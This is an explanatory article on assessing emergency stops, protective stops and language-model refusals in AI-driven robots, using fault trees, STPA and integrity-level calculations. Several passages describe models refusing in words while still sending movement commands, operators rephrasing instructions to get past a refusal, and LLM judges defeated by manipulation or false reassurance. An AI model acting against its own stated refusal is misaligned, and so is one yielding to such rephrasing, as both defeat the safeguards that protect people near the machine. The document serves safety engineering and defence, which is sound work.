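# Functional safety assessment of refusals and emergency stops in AI-driven robots

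## What stops, refusals and their assessment are

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system responding correctly to its inputs. In robotics, it mostly concerns functions that stop the machine, or keep it from acting, when people are in danger. People or organizations independent of the developers assess whether these functions will work when needed. They developed their methods on relays, guard doors and fixed programs. Some robots now take instructions in ordinary language and can refuse them, and it is not obvious how well the existing methods apply to them.

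### One cell, two stops and a refusal

A robot arm lifts hot castings out of a furnace and sets them on a cooling rack. A fence closes off three sides of the cell, and a light curtain, a row of infrared beams between two posts, covers the fourth. The operator types instructions in plain English from outside the cell, and a language model turns them into robot commands. He is behind schedule and instructs the robot to speed up, just as a colleague he cannot see walks through the light curtain.

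A *protective stop* is a stop that a protective device starts automatically, for example when a person's body breaks a beam. Every industrial robot must have an input for such devices, separate from the input for emergency stops, according to DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from the German accident insurers.

If a bystander sees her and hits the red button, the result is an *emergency stop*, which a person starts with a single action. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), or ISO 13850, sets the rules for it. The emergency stop must be available at all times and take priority over every other function, but designers may not use it in place of safeguards. Leuze, a maker of safety sensors, says it ranks below safeguards because a person has to trigger it. The bystander might have been looking the other way and failed to see her.

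Meanwhile the language model may decline the instruction to speed up, perhaps because a camera image shows someone inside the fence. This is a *refusal*, in which the machine does not carry out an instruction because doing so would be unsafe.

In this cell the refusal hardly matters. Once someone has pressed the emergency stop, ISO requires that no start command take effect on the stopped operations until a person resets the device by hand, and the reset itself must not set the machine moving. The arm therefore stays still whatever the language model answers. After a protective stop, Universal Robots, a manufacturer of small robot arms, allows its arms to resume either automatically or after a manual reset. Our colleague has walked through the light curtain, so its beams are clear again while she stands next to the arm. An automatic restart would endanger her, so the designer has to choose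 the manual reset.

Refusals matter most where no fixed device covers the hazard. For example, an operator might ask the robot to set the hot casting down on a plastic crate or hand it to him. Neither action breaks a light beam or opens a door, so no fixed device stops the robot. Unless somebody foresaw the case and wrote a rule for it, only a refusal by the language model can prevent a burn.

### The terms an assessor works with

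A *safety function* brings a machine to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to a specified hazard. This is close to the wording of IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, which Egawa and Mariani (2022) quote in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*. The specification is meant to state a trigger, an action and a time limit. IEC (2022), which publishes the standard, gives the example of a named valve that should open in two seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar. For the furnace cell, the equivalent would be that when anything interrupts the light curtain, the arm stops within a stated fraction of a second and stays still until someone resets it.

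The *safe state* is the condition of the machine in which the specified hazard is controlled. This is often, but not always, standstill without power. A *demand* is an occasion when someone needs the safety function, such as a person walking through the curtain.

A *dangerous failure* prevents the function from acting on a demand. For example, a relay's contacts may weld together, so that power keeps flowing after the stop signal. Production runs normally with welded contacts, so the fault may go unnoticed until the next demand unless an automatic check finds it. The opposite error is a *false stop*, a stop or refusal when there was no hazard. Dust on the light curtain can cause one. Engineers also call it a spurious or nuisance trip, and IEC 61508 classes the underlying fault as a "safe failure", according to a Schneider Electric glossary. That label is accurate only if stopping does no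 harm, a condition discussed later in this section.

ISO uses a second definition, under which a safety function is one whose failure can immediately increase risk. The two definitions give the same result for a light curtain but different results for a language model's refusal. If people near the robot rely on the model to decline dangerous instructions, a failure to decline immediately raises the risk, so the refusal is a safety function under ISO's definition even if nobody designed it as one. Under IEC's definition, a safety function is defined for a specific hazardous event, and the refusals of a model that has learned to turn down harmful requests in general are not tied to one. An assessor can do little with such a refusal until somebody writes down which hazard it is for and which instructions should trigger it.

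### Stop categories

Stops also differ in what happens to the power. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three numbered categories of stop. The categories are not ranked by urgency or reliability.

In stop category 0, the control system removes power from the motors immediately. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens emergency-stop circuit of this kind, in which two contactors (heavy-duty relays) cut the power.

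In a category 1 stop, the motors keep power while they bring the machine to rest, then lose it. With ABB's IRC5 robot controller, for example, the servo motors brake the arm and the drive units lose power after about one second, according to the product manual's section *Protective stop and emergency stop*.

A category 2 stop is a controlled stop that leaves the power on. When a light curtain triggers the protective stop on a Universal Robots arm, the arm holds its position under power while the controller checks that it does not move. DGUV accepts category 2 for a protective stop only with safe monitoring of the standstill.

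According to DGUV, a Category 0 stop at full speed wears the mechanical brakes and so makes the robot less safe, although the method seems cautious because it needs little more than a switch and a brake. Category 1 reduces this wear but relies on drive electronics that manufacturers do not normally build to safety standards. If those electronics fail during the stop, the arm may coast or even accelerate. The usual remedy is a safety-rated timer that cuts the power after a set period, regardless of what the electronics have done.

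DGUV judges the remaining risk acceptable partly because the same electronics run the arm all day, so a fault should already have shown up as a malfunction in production. This argument is reasonable for drives but does not apply to refusals, because a robot receives very few unsafe instructions in ordinary production.

### Three things called refusal

When a robot does not do as someone told it, any of three mechanisms may be responsible.

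The simplest kind of refusal is an *interlock*, a fixed rule in the control system that blocks an action while a stated machine condition holds. For example, an interlock can prevent a robot arm from starting in automatic mode while the fence door is open. An assessor can read the rule, list its inputs and test every combination. The interlock fails if a switch breaks or a wire shorts, and engineers have long experience of how often switches break.

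A robot may also do nothing because its planning software has found no acceptable plan. The software searches for a sequence of actions, or a path for the arm, that respects limits such as a prohibited zone, a maximum speed or a ban on tilting the load. To the operator, a failed search looks like a refusal, although no part of the software has classed the instruction as dangerous. The result is the same whether a person is in the way, a crate is in the wrong place or the search runs out of time. The dangerous failure occurs when the planner's map of the cell omits a person and the search returns a path through the space she occupies. An assessor can check the limits on paper, but it is much harder to check whether the map matches the cell at any given moment.

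A language model can also refuse an instruction. Its developers trained it on examples until it answered certain instructions with a sentence of refusal or an empty command, but no line of code lists the conditions under which it will do so. Rephrasing an instruction can change the outcome. In many systems, so can repeating it, because the software picks each word of the output partly by chance. A sentence of refusal keeps the arm still only if the surrounding software treats it as an order to send nothing to the motors. If speech and motor commands leave the model through separate outputs, the robot can refuse a movement in words and still perform it.

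The claim that a robot "refuses unsafe commands" could rest on any of these mechanisms, and they call for quite different evidence.

### When not acting is the hazard

A stop or refusal can cause harm, and the people who write machinery rules account for this. ISO requires an emergency stop to halt hazardous movements without creating additional hazards, and adds that some equipment, such as magnetic chucks and brakes, may need to keep running for this purpose. A magnetic chuck that loses power drops or throws its workpiece. Leuze gives the example of a vertical axis without a brake, which sinks under gravity even after the compressed air supply has safely shut down. European Union machinery law requires that loads not fall freely when the power supply fails. Ding and colleagues note that cutting power to a humanoid in mid-stride is itself hazardous because the robot falls over.

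ISO also requires that nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing the emergency stop button. The designer must therefore weigh them in advance and decide how the machine will come to rest from any position and with any load.

Usually, nobody has prepared for a language model's refusal in this way. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a hot casting to the rack when the operator types that it should use the workbench instead. The model detects a person near the bench in the camera image and refuses. The arm stops halfway, holding the casting over the walkway while the gripper heats up, and the person may assume the robot has finished because it isn't moving. A refusal before the arm picked anything up would have created no hazard. Halfway through, the safe state is an empty gripper with the casting on the rack, and reaching it takes several more movements, each of which somebody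 must have planned and checked beforehand.

So the specification of a refusal has to state what the robot does next, for every stage of the task where it can refuse. Egawa and Mariani describe a suitable pattern from a draft technical report on AI and functional safety (ISO/IEC TR 5469). Engineers pair the learned component with a simple back-up function built without AI, and the system switches to the back-up when it detects an unsafe condition. The back-up can do nothing where that is safe, but in the furnace cell it would have to be a fixed routine that returns the casting to the rack.

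The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, addresses a milder version of the same problem. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that it introduces a "normal stop", for example for the end of a shift, which should not accidentally release the load. One purpose is to discourage staff from using the emergency stop to switch the robot off.

### Two kinds of failure, and what the grades mean

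A *random hardware failure* comes from wear or physical breakdown, such as a spring weakening or a relay's contacts welding together. Nobody can predict which relay will fail next, but a manufacturer that has tested thousands can give a failure rate. A *systematic failure* comes from a mistake in specification, design, software or training, and it recurs whenever its conditions recur. For example, if the designer of a robot cell forgot that people can crawl under the light curtain, every copy of the cell has that gap from the first day.

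Systematic failures may well be the larger problem. The IEC summarises a study in which Britain's Health and Safety Executive traced 34 incidents involving control systems to the phase of work where each originated. Specification accounted for 44%, design and implementation for 15%, installation and commissioning for 6%, operation and maintenance for 15%, and changes after commissioning for 20%. Nearly two thirds of the failures were therefore in place before the equipment entered service. The sample is small and includes only cases where something had gone wrong, so the percentages can't be generalised to all machines, but they make it seem unlikely that better relays would solve most of the problem.

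Software does not wear out. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* reproduces ISO wording that defines a bug as a fault that exists beforehand and causes a failure when the input data activate it. A language model's failure to refuse belongs in this class. When the model's choice of words involves some chance, it may decline an instruction nine times and comply on the tenth, which looks just like a random failure in a test log. But no part has degraded, and swapping the unit for an identical one does not remove the fault. The draft third edition of IEC's definitions, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds terms for artificial intelligence as a class of software technology.

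Engineers grade how dependable a safety function must be. IEC 61508 has four *safety integrity levels*, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, with SIL 4 the most demanding. Each step up means roughly ten times more risk reduction. IEC gives the example of a machine that would kill one person about every ten years if it had no protection. A SIL 1 function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 would lower this to one death about every 800 years, but would not make the accident less severe. Machinery builders more often use the *performance levels* of ISO 13849-1, which run from PL a to PL e. The required level depends on judgements of how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. In the furnace cell, a crushing injury would be serious and people seldom enter, but someone beside a fast arm has little chance of dodging it, so the required level is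 PL d.

A grade applies to a single safety function, not to a whole robot. IBF Solutions reports that the new ISO 10218 sets a default of PL d or SIL 2 for a protective stop, but only PL c or SIL 1 for an emergency stop. The lower grade makes sense if the emergency stop supplements other protection, though it may surprise people who think it is the main protection. Designers can depart from these defaults if they do a more thorough risk assessment.

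High grades also require stricter development methods, because nobody can calculate a rate for development mistakes as they can for relay failures. The IEC says that the failures these mistakes cause, called systematic failures, were the reason for inventing the SIL.

### From a typed sentence to a moving arm

In a *language-driven robot*, a language model or vision-language model interprets instructions and selects actions. Designs vary, but a typed or spoken instruction commonly passes through the stages below. The last row is separate from the others.

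| Stage | What it does | Where a stop or refusal can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard or speech recogniser | Delivers the instruction as text | A recognised stop word can halt the robot; a misheard one cannot |
| Language model | Combines the text with camera images and standing instructions, and selects actions | The model declines |
| Planner | Turns each action into a path within set limits | The planner finds no permitted action |
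| Robot controller | Turns the path into commands for each joint | An interlock blocks the action |
| Drives and brakes | Move and hold the arm | Every stop takes physical effect here |
| Safety controller, on its own circuit | Monitors the light curtain, door switches and red buttons | Protective stop and emergency stop |

Some newer robots merge the middle steps of this chain into one network, which takes in the images and the instruction and outputs motor targets directly, many times a second. This gives fluent movement but leaves no written plan that a rule or an assessor could check before the arm moves. There may also be no separate planner that can fail to find a plan.

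The safety controller forms a separate chain, which IEC describes as a sensor, a logic solver and a final element such as a valve or contactor. DGUV states that the program a robot runs for its production task does not normally meet safety requirements, so protection needs an independent two-channel system that can override that program. The language model is on the production side. Whatever speed it commands, the safety controller limits the arm to 250 millimetres per second, the upper limit ISO 10218 sets for reduced speed, whenever that limit is in force.

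Egawa and Mariani distinguish between putting ordinary safety functions around equipment that an AI controls and putting AI inside the safety function itself. The light curtain in the furnace cell is an example of the first, and there an assessor can largely ignore what the language model does. The second arises as soon as anyone counts on the model to keep people safe by refusing.

Developers can build in a refusal without relying on it in the safety argument. Ding and colleagues did this with a stop on their test robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid. The stop uses an onboard laser scanner to halt the robot short of obstacles. They kept it running but left it out of the safety argument because they had not established its performance level, its diagnostic coverage (the share of dangerous failures that automatic checks detect) or its independence. A language model's refusal can be treated the same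 way, as extra protection that the safety argument does not rely on. This is harder in the case of the casting on the plastic crate, where there may be no other safeguard to rely on.

### The assessor's question

An assessor checks whether each of these functions acts on every demand, in time, and only then. For the light curtain, a demand is a broken beam. The curtain acts in time if the arm is at rest before a walking person can reach it, which depends on both the stopping time and the distance from curtain to arm. A stop with nobody there is a false stop.

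The same terms are harder to define for a refusal. The demands are all the unsafe instructions that anyone might give, in any phrasing and any state of the cell, and no one can list them all. A refusal is in time if it comes before the movement becomes dangerous, which may be well before it looks dangerous. A model that refused everything would never miss a demand, so a count of correct refusals is of little use without a count of false ones.

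No single method is enough to assess a stop or refusal function. Fault analysis identifies which combinations of faults would defeat the function, and reliability calculations estimate the rate of random faults. Audits of the development process look for mistakes that can't be assigned a failure rate. Tests on the physical machine measure whether it stops in time, while statistical testing and operating hours indicate how often the function fails when needed. Learned components are also tested by presenting the model with unsafe instructions or hard-to-see people and counting the outcomes. Accident reports and records of disabled safeguards cover cases that people using the other methods didn't anticipate.

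## Fault-tree analysis of a stop and of a refusal

An assessor needs to know which faults would defeat a stop or a refusal before estimating how likely they are. A common way to find them is a *fault tree*, in which an analyst starts from one unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it. The method came out of American missile and aerospace programmes in the 1960s. The *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1981, became the leading guide. NASA reissued an extended version, the *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* by Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, in 2002.

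### Building a tree

The unwanted event at the top of the tree is called the *top event*. Vesely and colleagues require every event in the tree to state what the fault is and when it occurs. "The arm keeps moving while a person is in the zone" meets this requirement, but "the arm moves" does not, because the arm is supposed to move in normal operation. A top event as broad as "the robot hurts someone" would make the analysis unmanageable, while a very narrow one would miss most of what could go wrong. For the Minuteman missile, analysts needed only three trees, one of them for accidental ignition of the motor.

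Gates connect each event to the events below it. An *OR gate* means any one of the lower events is enough to cause the event above, and an *AND gate* means all of them must occur. The branches end in *basic events*, which the analyst does not break down further. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise stopping at the level where good failure data exist, which is usually a whole valve or pump rather than its parts. If an event matters little, or nobody has the information to analyse it, the analyst marks it with a diamond as an *undeveloped event*.

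The main rule of the handbook's method is to trace a failure back one immediate cause at a time. If the arm kept moving, the immediate cause is that the motors still had power, and they had power because the contactors stayed closed. Either the contactors stayed closed despite a signal to open, or no signal reached them. Only the second case leads back towards the light curtain, so an analyst who blamed the curtain straight away would miss welded contactors.

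The analyst extracts the *minimal cut sets* from the finished tree. PTC's *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA) Overview*, a software vendor's help page, defines these as the smallest sets of events that together cause the top event. If you remove any event from such a set, the rest are not enough to cause it. Assessors look first for cut sets with only one event, because a single fault can then defeat the whole function.

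*Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) works in the opposite direction from a fault tree. The analyst lists the parts and the ways each can fail, then determines what each failure would do to the machine. For a circuit with two contactors in series, the entry for the first one welding shut would be "no effect, the second still cuts the power", and the entry for the second would be the same with the contactors swapped. Both entries are correct, but neither covers the case where both weld shut, because the analyst considers one fault at a time.

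Stamatelatos and colleagues write that analysts cannot fix this by joining FMEA tables into a tree, because the tables do not record how the causes relate to each other. They recommend using FMEA to check a finished tree. NASA relied on FMEA and similar methods for many years after an early calculation for the Apollo programme gave a discouragingly low chance of success. It returned to fault trees after the Challenger accident in 1986.

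### The protective stop as a fault tree

In the furnace cell, suppose that the safety controller performs a category 0 stop through two contactors in series, either of which can cut the motor power alone. Written compactly, the tree looks like this:

```
The arm keeps moving while a person is in the zone
(OR: any one of these)
├─ Detection: the light curtain sends no stop signal
├─ Logic: the safety controller does not act on the signal
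└─ Power removal: both contactors stay closed
   (OR: any one of these)
   ├─ The contactors fail separately
   │  (AND: both of these)
   │  ├─ Contactor 1 stays closed
   │  └─ Contactor 2 stays closed
   └─ One cause keeps both contactors closed
```

Three of this tree's four minimal cut sets contain a single event. A real analysis would divide the detection and logic events further, because safety-rated curtains and controllers normally also have two internal channels.

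The last line of the tree is a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent channels at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each contactor has a probability of 0.001 of staying closed when a demand comes, and that 10% of those failures come from a cause that affects both. That leaves 0.0009 for each contactor's independent failures. The chance that both fail independently is 0.0009 × 0.0009, or about 0.0000008. The chance of a common-cause failure is 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.0001, which is more than a hundred times larger. These assumptions therefore imply about one failure in ten thousand demands, whereas multiplying 0.001 by 0.001 would give one in a million.

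A small common-cause share is enough to produce this effect. Stamatelatos and colleagues give an example with three redundant components, each with a failure probability of 0.001, and a common-cause share of 1%. The probability that all three fail independently is one in a billion, while the probability that they all fail from a common cause is one in a hundred thousand.

The assessor can also use the tree to compare remedies. The table applies three of them to the two contactors.

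| Design | Independent failure of all contactors | Common-cause failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two contactors, as above | 0.0000008 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| A third contactor of the same type | 0.0000000007 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Two contactors, each half as likely to fail | 0.0000002 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Two contactors, common-cause share cut to 1% | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

The third contactor makes almost no difference, so the assessor should ask what the two existing ones have in common. Stamatelatos and colleagues list design and material flaws, installation errors, maintenance errors and harsh environments as shared causes of failure. In the furnace cell, both contactors may come from the same batch, sit in the same hot cabinet and carry the same current. Buying them from different makers would protect against a bad batch but not against the heat. An automatic check after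 every stop would catch one welded contactor before the other failed, but would come too late if a short circuit welded both at once.

These figures cover only the faults in the tree. Vesely and colleagues call results like 10⁻¹⁶ absurd, because the system will fail far more often in some way the analyst left out. The tree above has no event for failed brakes or for a person who crawls under the curtain. An analyst can add an event for the crawling person but has no failure rate for it, as with any specification mistake.

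### The refusal as a fault tree

For the refusal, the top event is that the robot carries out an unsafe instruction. The analysis needs a specific hazard, so suppose the operator asks the arm to hand him a casting hot enough to burn him. His instruction is a condition for the accident, not a fault in the robot, so the tree covers the ways the robot can fail to refuse it.

```
The arm carries out an unsafe instruction
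(OR: any one of these)
├─ The model lacks the machine state it needs
├─ The model misreads the instruction
├─ The model has the facts but wrongly judges the action safe
└─ The model refuses in words, but movement commands still go out
```

The first branch exists because the same words can be safe or unsafe depending on the state of the machine. "Hand me the casting" is dangerous a minute after the casting leaves the furnace and harmless a day later. Without a temperature reading, the model receives identical input in both cases, and no decision based on the text alone can be right both times, as Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) prove in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*. Vesely and colleagues use the term *command fault* for a component that works properly but at the wrong time or place, typically because of a bad signal from elsewhere. A model without the temperature reading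 is a similar case, and a better model would not help.

A misreading can start in the speech recogniser, which might drop the word "don't", or in the model, which might take "the other one" to mean the wrong casting. In the third branch, the model receives the right words and a temperature reading of 400 degrees but still accepts the request, perhaps because the operator mentioned that he has gloves.

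The fourth branch can occur only in designs that separate speech from motor commands. Taukoor and colleagues cite two studies of software agents in which models refused in text but took the prohibited action anyway. A tester who read only the replies would count these cases as successful refusals.

This tree contains no AND gate, so every minimal cut set has a single member. Ordinary engineering can deal with much of the first and fourth branches. Designers can wire the temperature reading through to the model and write software that blocks all movement until it receives an explicit acceptance. An assessor can then inspect and test both measures much as they would an interlock.

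The "No Miracles Rule" of Vesely and colleagues requires the analyst to assume that a component operates normally if its normal operation would pass a fault along. The planner might happen to find no path to the operator's hand, but the analyst can't count on that in the fault tree.

### A second model as checker

A second language model can check the first one's decision to catch misreading and misjudgement. The robot then moves only if both models accept the instruction, which adds an AND gate to the tree. If each model wrongly accepted 2% of unsafe instructions and their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, of them.

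If half of each model's failures occur on instructions where the other also fails, the shared failures come to 1% and the independent double failures to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, so the pair fails about 1% of the time. The checker therefore halves the failure rate, whereas multiplying the two models' failure rates would give a fiftyfold improvement. These numbers, like those for the contactors, are illustrative.

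Evidence from other tasks suggests that language models share many of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) examined ten language models that acted as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of pairs of models. Ten such judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. For two models that each fail 2% of the time, a correlation of 0.21 would mean a joint failure rate of 0.0004 + 0.21 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.45%. This is lower than the 1% above but about eleven times the rate for independent models. The correlation would need to be measured for robot commands before being used there, and an average can hide particular instructions on which nearly every model fails.

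Buying contactors from different makers is a standard defence against shared faults. Using language models from different developers probably helps too, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more shared errors among models with the same developer or base architecture. However, it also reports more shared errors among more accurate models. A better checker would make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them might be ones the first model also makes.

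Models of different types may still fail together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that their errors remained correlated. It lists overly literal reading and shared training among the possible explanations, but its data could not separate them. An assessor can ask for contactors from separate batches, but it is harder to specify how two models must differ for their errors to be independent.

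The checker also does not protect against faults in inputs that both models share. If neither model receives the casting's temperature, neither can refuse because of it. The analyst therefore has to place that event above the AND gate, as a single fault that defeats both models, and should not include it in the common-cause share.

A fixed rule that blocks any hand-over above a set temperature would have much less in common with the first model. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the general case for such separate safeguards in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*. They want checks outside the model that nothing can bypass when the robot acts, and they note that manipulation and invented facts can defeat language-model judges. They also concede that filters on physical movement can't detect that handing someone a knife is dangerous.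 The fixed rule has the same limit, because it protects only against hazards that somebody foresaw.

### Whether a misjudgement can have a probability

The calculation with two models treated misjudgement as a basic event with a probability of 2%. Some engineers would object that misjudgement is a systematic failure, and that only random hardware failures have rates.

A fault tree can reasonably include a model's failure to refuse an unsafe instruction and give that failure a probability. Vesely and colleagues allow fault trees to include human errors and any other relevant event as well as hardware failures, and analysts regularly give human errors a probability. The model's weakness may stay the same, but nobody controls which instructions it receives. Even a model that always gives the same answer to the same words will fail on some fraction of the unsafe instructions it receives, and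 testers can estimate that fraction from a sample.

The fraction of unsafe instructions that a model wrongly accepts depends on the mix of instructions as much as on the model. Suppose that a model wrongly accepts 1% of plainly worded unsafe instructions and 20% of those that contain a false reassurance, such as "it has cooled down". It then accepts about 1.2% of all unsafe instructions if one in a hundred contains a reassurance, and 10.5% if half do.

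A contactor's failure rate, like a refusal's, depends on how people use it, but its manufacturer can state the currents and temperatures for which the rate holds. Nobody has an equivalent specification for the wording of instructions. An operator in a hurry who finds a phrase that gets past the refusal will probably use it again, so the failures won't be independent.

Fault trees usually include human errors of omission, such as not responding to an alarm. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, analysts generally leave out errors of commission, in which a person does something inappropriate, because they can't set bounds on what the person might do or estimate how likely it is. A language model that works out its own way to carry out a vague instruction presents the same difficulty.

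These objections count more against assigning a probability to misjudgement than against including it in the tree. It belongs there because leaving it out would hide a single fault that defeats the function. But unless testers can show that the instructions in service resemble the ones they sampled, the analyst should treat misjudgement as an undeveloped event and calculate as if the model never refused. If other safeguards make that result tolerable, the analysis doesn't need a probability for misjudgement. The hot casting may have no other safeguard, in which case the analysis can't produce a defensible figure.

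### Hazards in which nothing has failed

Fault trees are also awkward for back-and-forth exchanges. After a refusal, the operator may rephrase the instruction, and the model's next answer depends on what both have said so far. In a tree, the model's answer would appear among its own causes. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise cutting such loops and counting only the internal failures of each side. That is sensible for a pump and its controller, but in the furnace cell it would leave out the operator's persistence, which may be the main hazard.

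The main rival for faults of this kind is *systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA). The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls the machine, which control actions each controller can take, and what feedback it receives. For every control action, the analyst then goes through four ways in which it could be unsafe and turns each hazard into a requirement. For the refusal, the results might look like this:

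| Type of unsafe control action | Example in the furnace cell | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The model agrees to hand over a hot casting | Block hand-overs above a set temperature |
| Given when it creates a hazard | The model refuses halfway, with the casting over the walkway | After a refusal in mid-task, take the casting to the rack |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The model refuses after the arm has started towards the operator | No movement until the decision is complete |
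| Ended too soon or kept up too long | The refusal lapses when the operator repeats himself | Keep the refusal in force until the machine state changes |

The fault tree for the refusal does not include the case in the second row, because the tree's top event is the robot carrying out an unsafe instruction, and in this case the robot declined an instruction. An analyst would need to think of a new top event to find it.

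STPA can also reveal accidents in which every part works as its designers intended. Suppose a protective stop interrupts the arm on its way to the rack. The operator moves the rack to reach something behind it, leaves the cell and resets the stop. The language model then resumes its earlier plan, which relies on the rack's old position. The curtain, the contactors and the reset all worked correctly, and the plan was correct when the model made it.

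Published hazard analyses of language-driven robots appear to be rare. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) cites a 2021 STPA case study of a collaborative robot by Adriaensen and colleagues, but that study predates robots of this kind. The closest match is probably *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which applies STPA to a hazard-analysis tool built on a language model. The controllers in that analysis include the model, a layer of automatic checks and the engineer on call. One hazard it identified is that the model's governing instructions might change between runs. A robot maker would create the same hazard by editing the model's standing instructions after certification.

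More often, researchers have asked language models to do the analysis. *FTA generation using GenAI with an Autonomy sensor Usecase* (2024) reports that Google's Gemini produced a generic tree that did not mention lidar when asked for a fault tree of a lidar sensor, and that ChatGPT drew a picture without the standard gates. Both models are now well out of date, and newer ones may well do better, but a missing branch in a plausible tree would be harder to spot than these failures.

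STPA takes a lot of expert labour, which *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes as the main obstacle to its use. It also produces requirements without probabilities, so it can't show that a function reaches SIL 2 or PL d. Assessors can reasonably use both methods, using STPA to identify which events need a fault tree and fault trees to work out how hardware could cause them.

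## Reliability calculations and integrity levels

A fault tree shows which combinations of faults would defeat a stop. To decide whether the stop is reliable enough, an assessor compares how often it is allowed to fail, which depends on the danger, with how often it will probably fail, which depends on its parts and how they are connected.

### Setting the required level

ISO 13849-1 derives the required performance level from the severity of the possible injury, exposure to the hazard and the possibility of avoiding it, each rated at one of two levels. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) explains how to choose the ratings. Severity is S1 if the injury normally heals and S2 if it is permanent or fatal. Exposure is F2 if people reach into the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes or spend more than 5% of the operating time there, and F1 otherwise.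 Avoidability is P1 if a person could get clear under certain conditions and P2 if they could hardly do so.

| Severity and exposure | Person could get clear (P1) | Person scarcely could (P2) |
|---|---|---|
| S1, F1 | PL a | PL b |
| S1, F2 | PL b | PL c |
| S2, F1 | PL c | PL d |
| S2, F2 | PL d | PL e |

The PL d given earlier for the furnace cell corresponds to S2, F1 and P2. If the operator had to go in every ten minutes to clear castings, the cell would need PL e. Hauke and colleagues reach PL e for a paper-cutting guillotine, where the operator's hands are under the knife in every cycle.

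The designer has to judge whether a person could avoid the hazard if the control system failed. Rollers that move towards the operator's hand can't trap it in normal operation, but a control fault could reverse them so that they draw it in. The 2023 edition of the standard gives more guidance on this, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023). A hazard is rated P2 if it arises quickly, leaves no room to escape or is hard to perceive. A language-driven robot will often meet the criterion of being hard to perceive, since a bystander who hasn't seen the typed instruction can't tell where the arm will go next.

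### Failures per hour and failures per demand

Engineers express a safety function's reliability as either *PFH*, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour, or *PFD*, the average probability that the function fails on a demand. PFH applies when demands come more than once a year, and PFD when they are less frequent. DGUV notes that ISO 13849-1 covers only the more frequent demands and refers designers to IEC 61508 for the less frequent ones.

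If people walk through a light curtain every day, nearly every dangerous failure of the curtain will put someone in danger within a day or so, so the relevant measure is how often these failures occur. A valve that shuts off the gas to a furnace might be needed only once in ten years. It could fail and be repaired in the meantime without endangering anyone, so the relevant measure is the probability that it is broken when it is needed.

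The table combines the bands of both standards. Each band includes its lower limit and excludes its upper one.

| SIL | PL | PFH (per hour) | PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
| 1 | b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 1 | c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 3 | e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 4 | none | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

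The PFD limits are 10,000 times the PFH limits, and 10,000 is roughly the number of hours in a year.

### The simplified formulas

Take a single gas valve. Let λ be the hourly rate of dangerous failures that no automatic check detects, and T the number of hours between full tests by maintenance staff. Just after a test, the valve is almost certainly working. The chance that it has failed then grows steadily to about λT just before the next test, so on average it is half of that:

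PFD ≈ λT / 2

With two valves in series, either of which can shut off the gas, both must fail. If β is the share of failures with a common cause, the result is:

PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2

The first term is the average chance that both valves have failed independently. This chance grows with the square of the time since the last test, so its average over the test interval is a third of its final value. The second term treats a common-cause failure like the failure of a single valve.

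Suppose λ is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one undetected dangerous failure in about 230 years, and staff test once a year. One valve then has a PFD of about 0.0022, which is in the SIL 2 band. Two valves with a β of 10% have a PFD of about 0.00022, in the SIL 3 band, and nearly all of it comes from common-cause failures. But testing the single valve every month gives 0.00018, slightly lower than the PFD of two valves tested yearly. IEC 61508 also restricts the SIL that a designer can claim for a single channel, so the designer may need the second valve anyway.

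The corresponding formulas for frequent demands are:

- one channel: PFH ≈ λ
- two channels: PFH ≈ (1 − β)²λ²T + βλ

With the same values, these formulas give 5 × 10⁻⁷ and about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The formula for one channel no longer includes the test interval, because the next demand will usually come before the next test.

All four formulas assume that the failure rate is constant, that λT is small, and that every test finds every fault and leads to a prompt repair. Real tests miss some faults, so the true values are somewhat worse.

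### Component life, automatic checks and structure

Machinery designers usually start from the *mean time to dangerous failure* (MTTFD), which is one divided by the total rate of dangerous failures, detected or not. Because it is a statistical mean, a particular part may fail earlier or later. For parts that wear with use, manufacturers state a B10D, the number of cycles after which 10% have failed dangerously. The designer divides this by a tenth of the yearly number of cycles to get the MTTFD in years. For instance, a contactor with a B10D of one million that switches 80,000 times a year has an MTTFD of 125 years, which would halve if production doubled.

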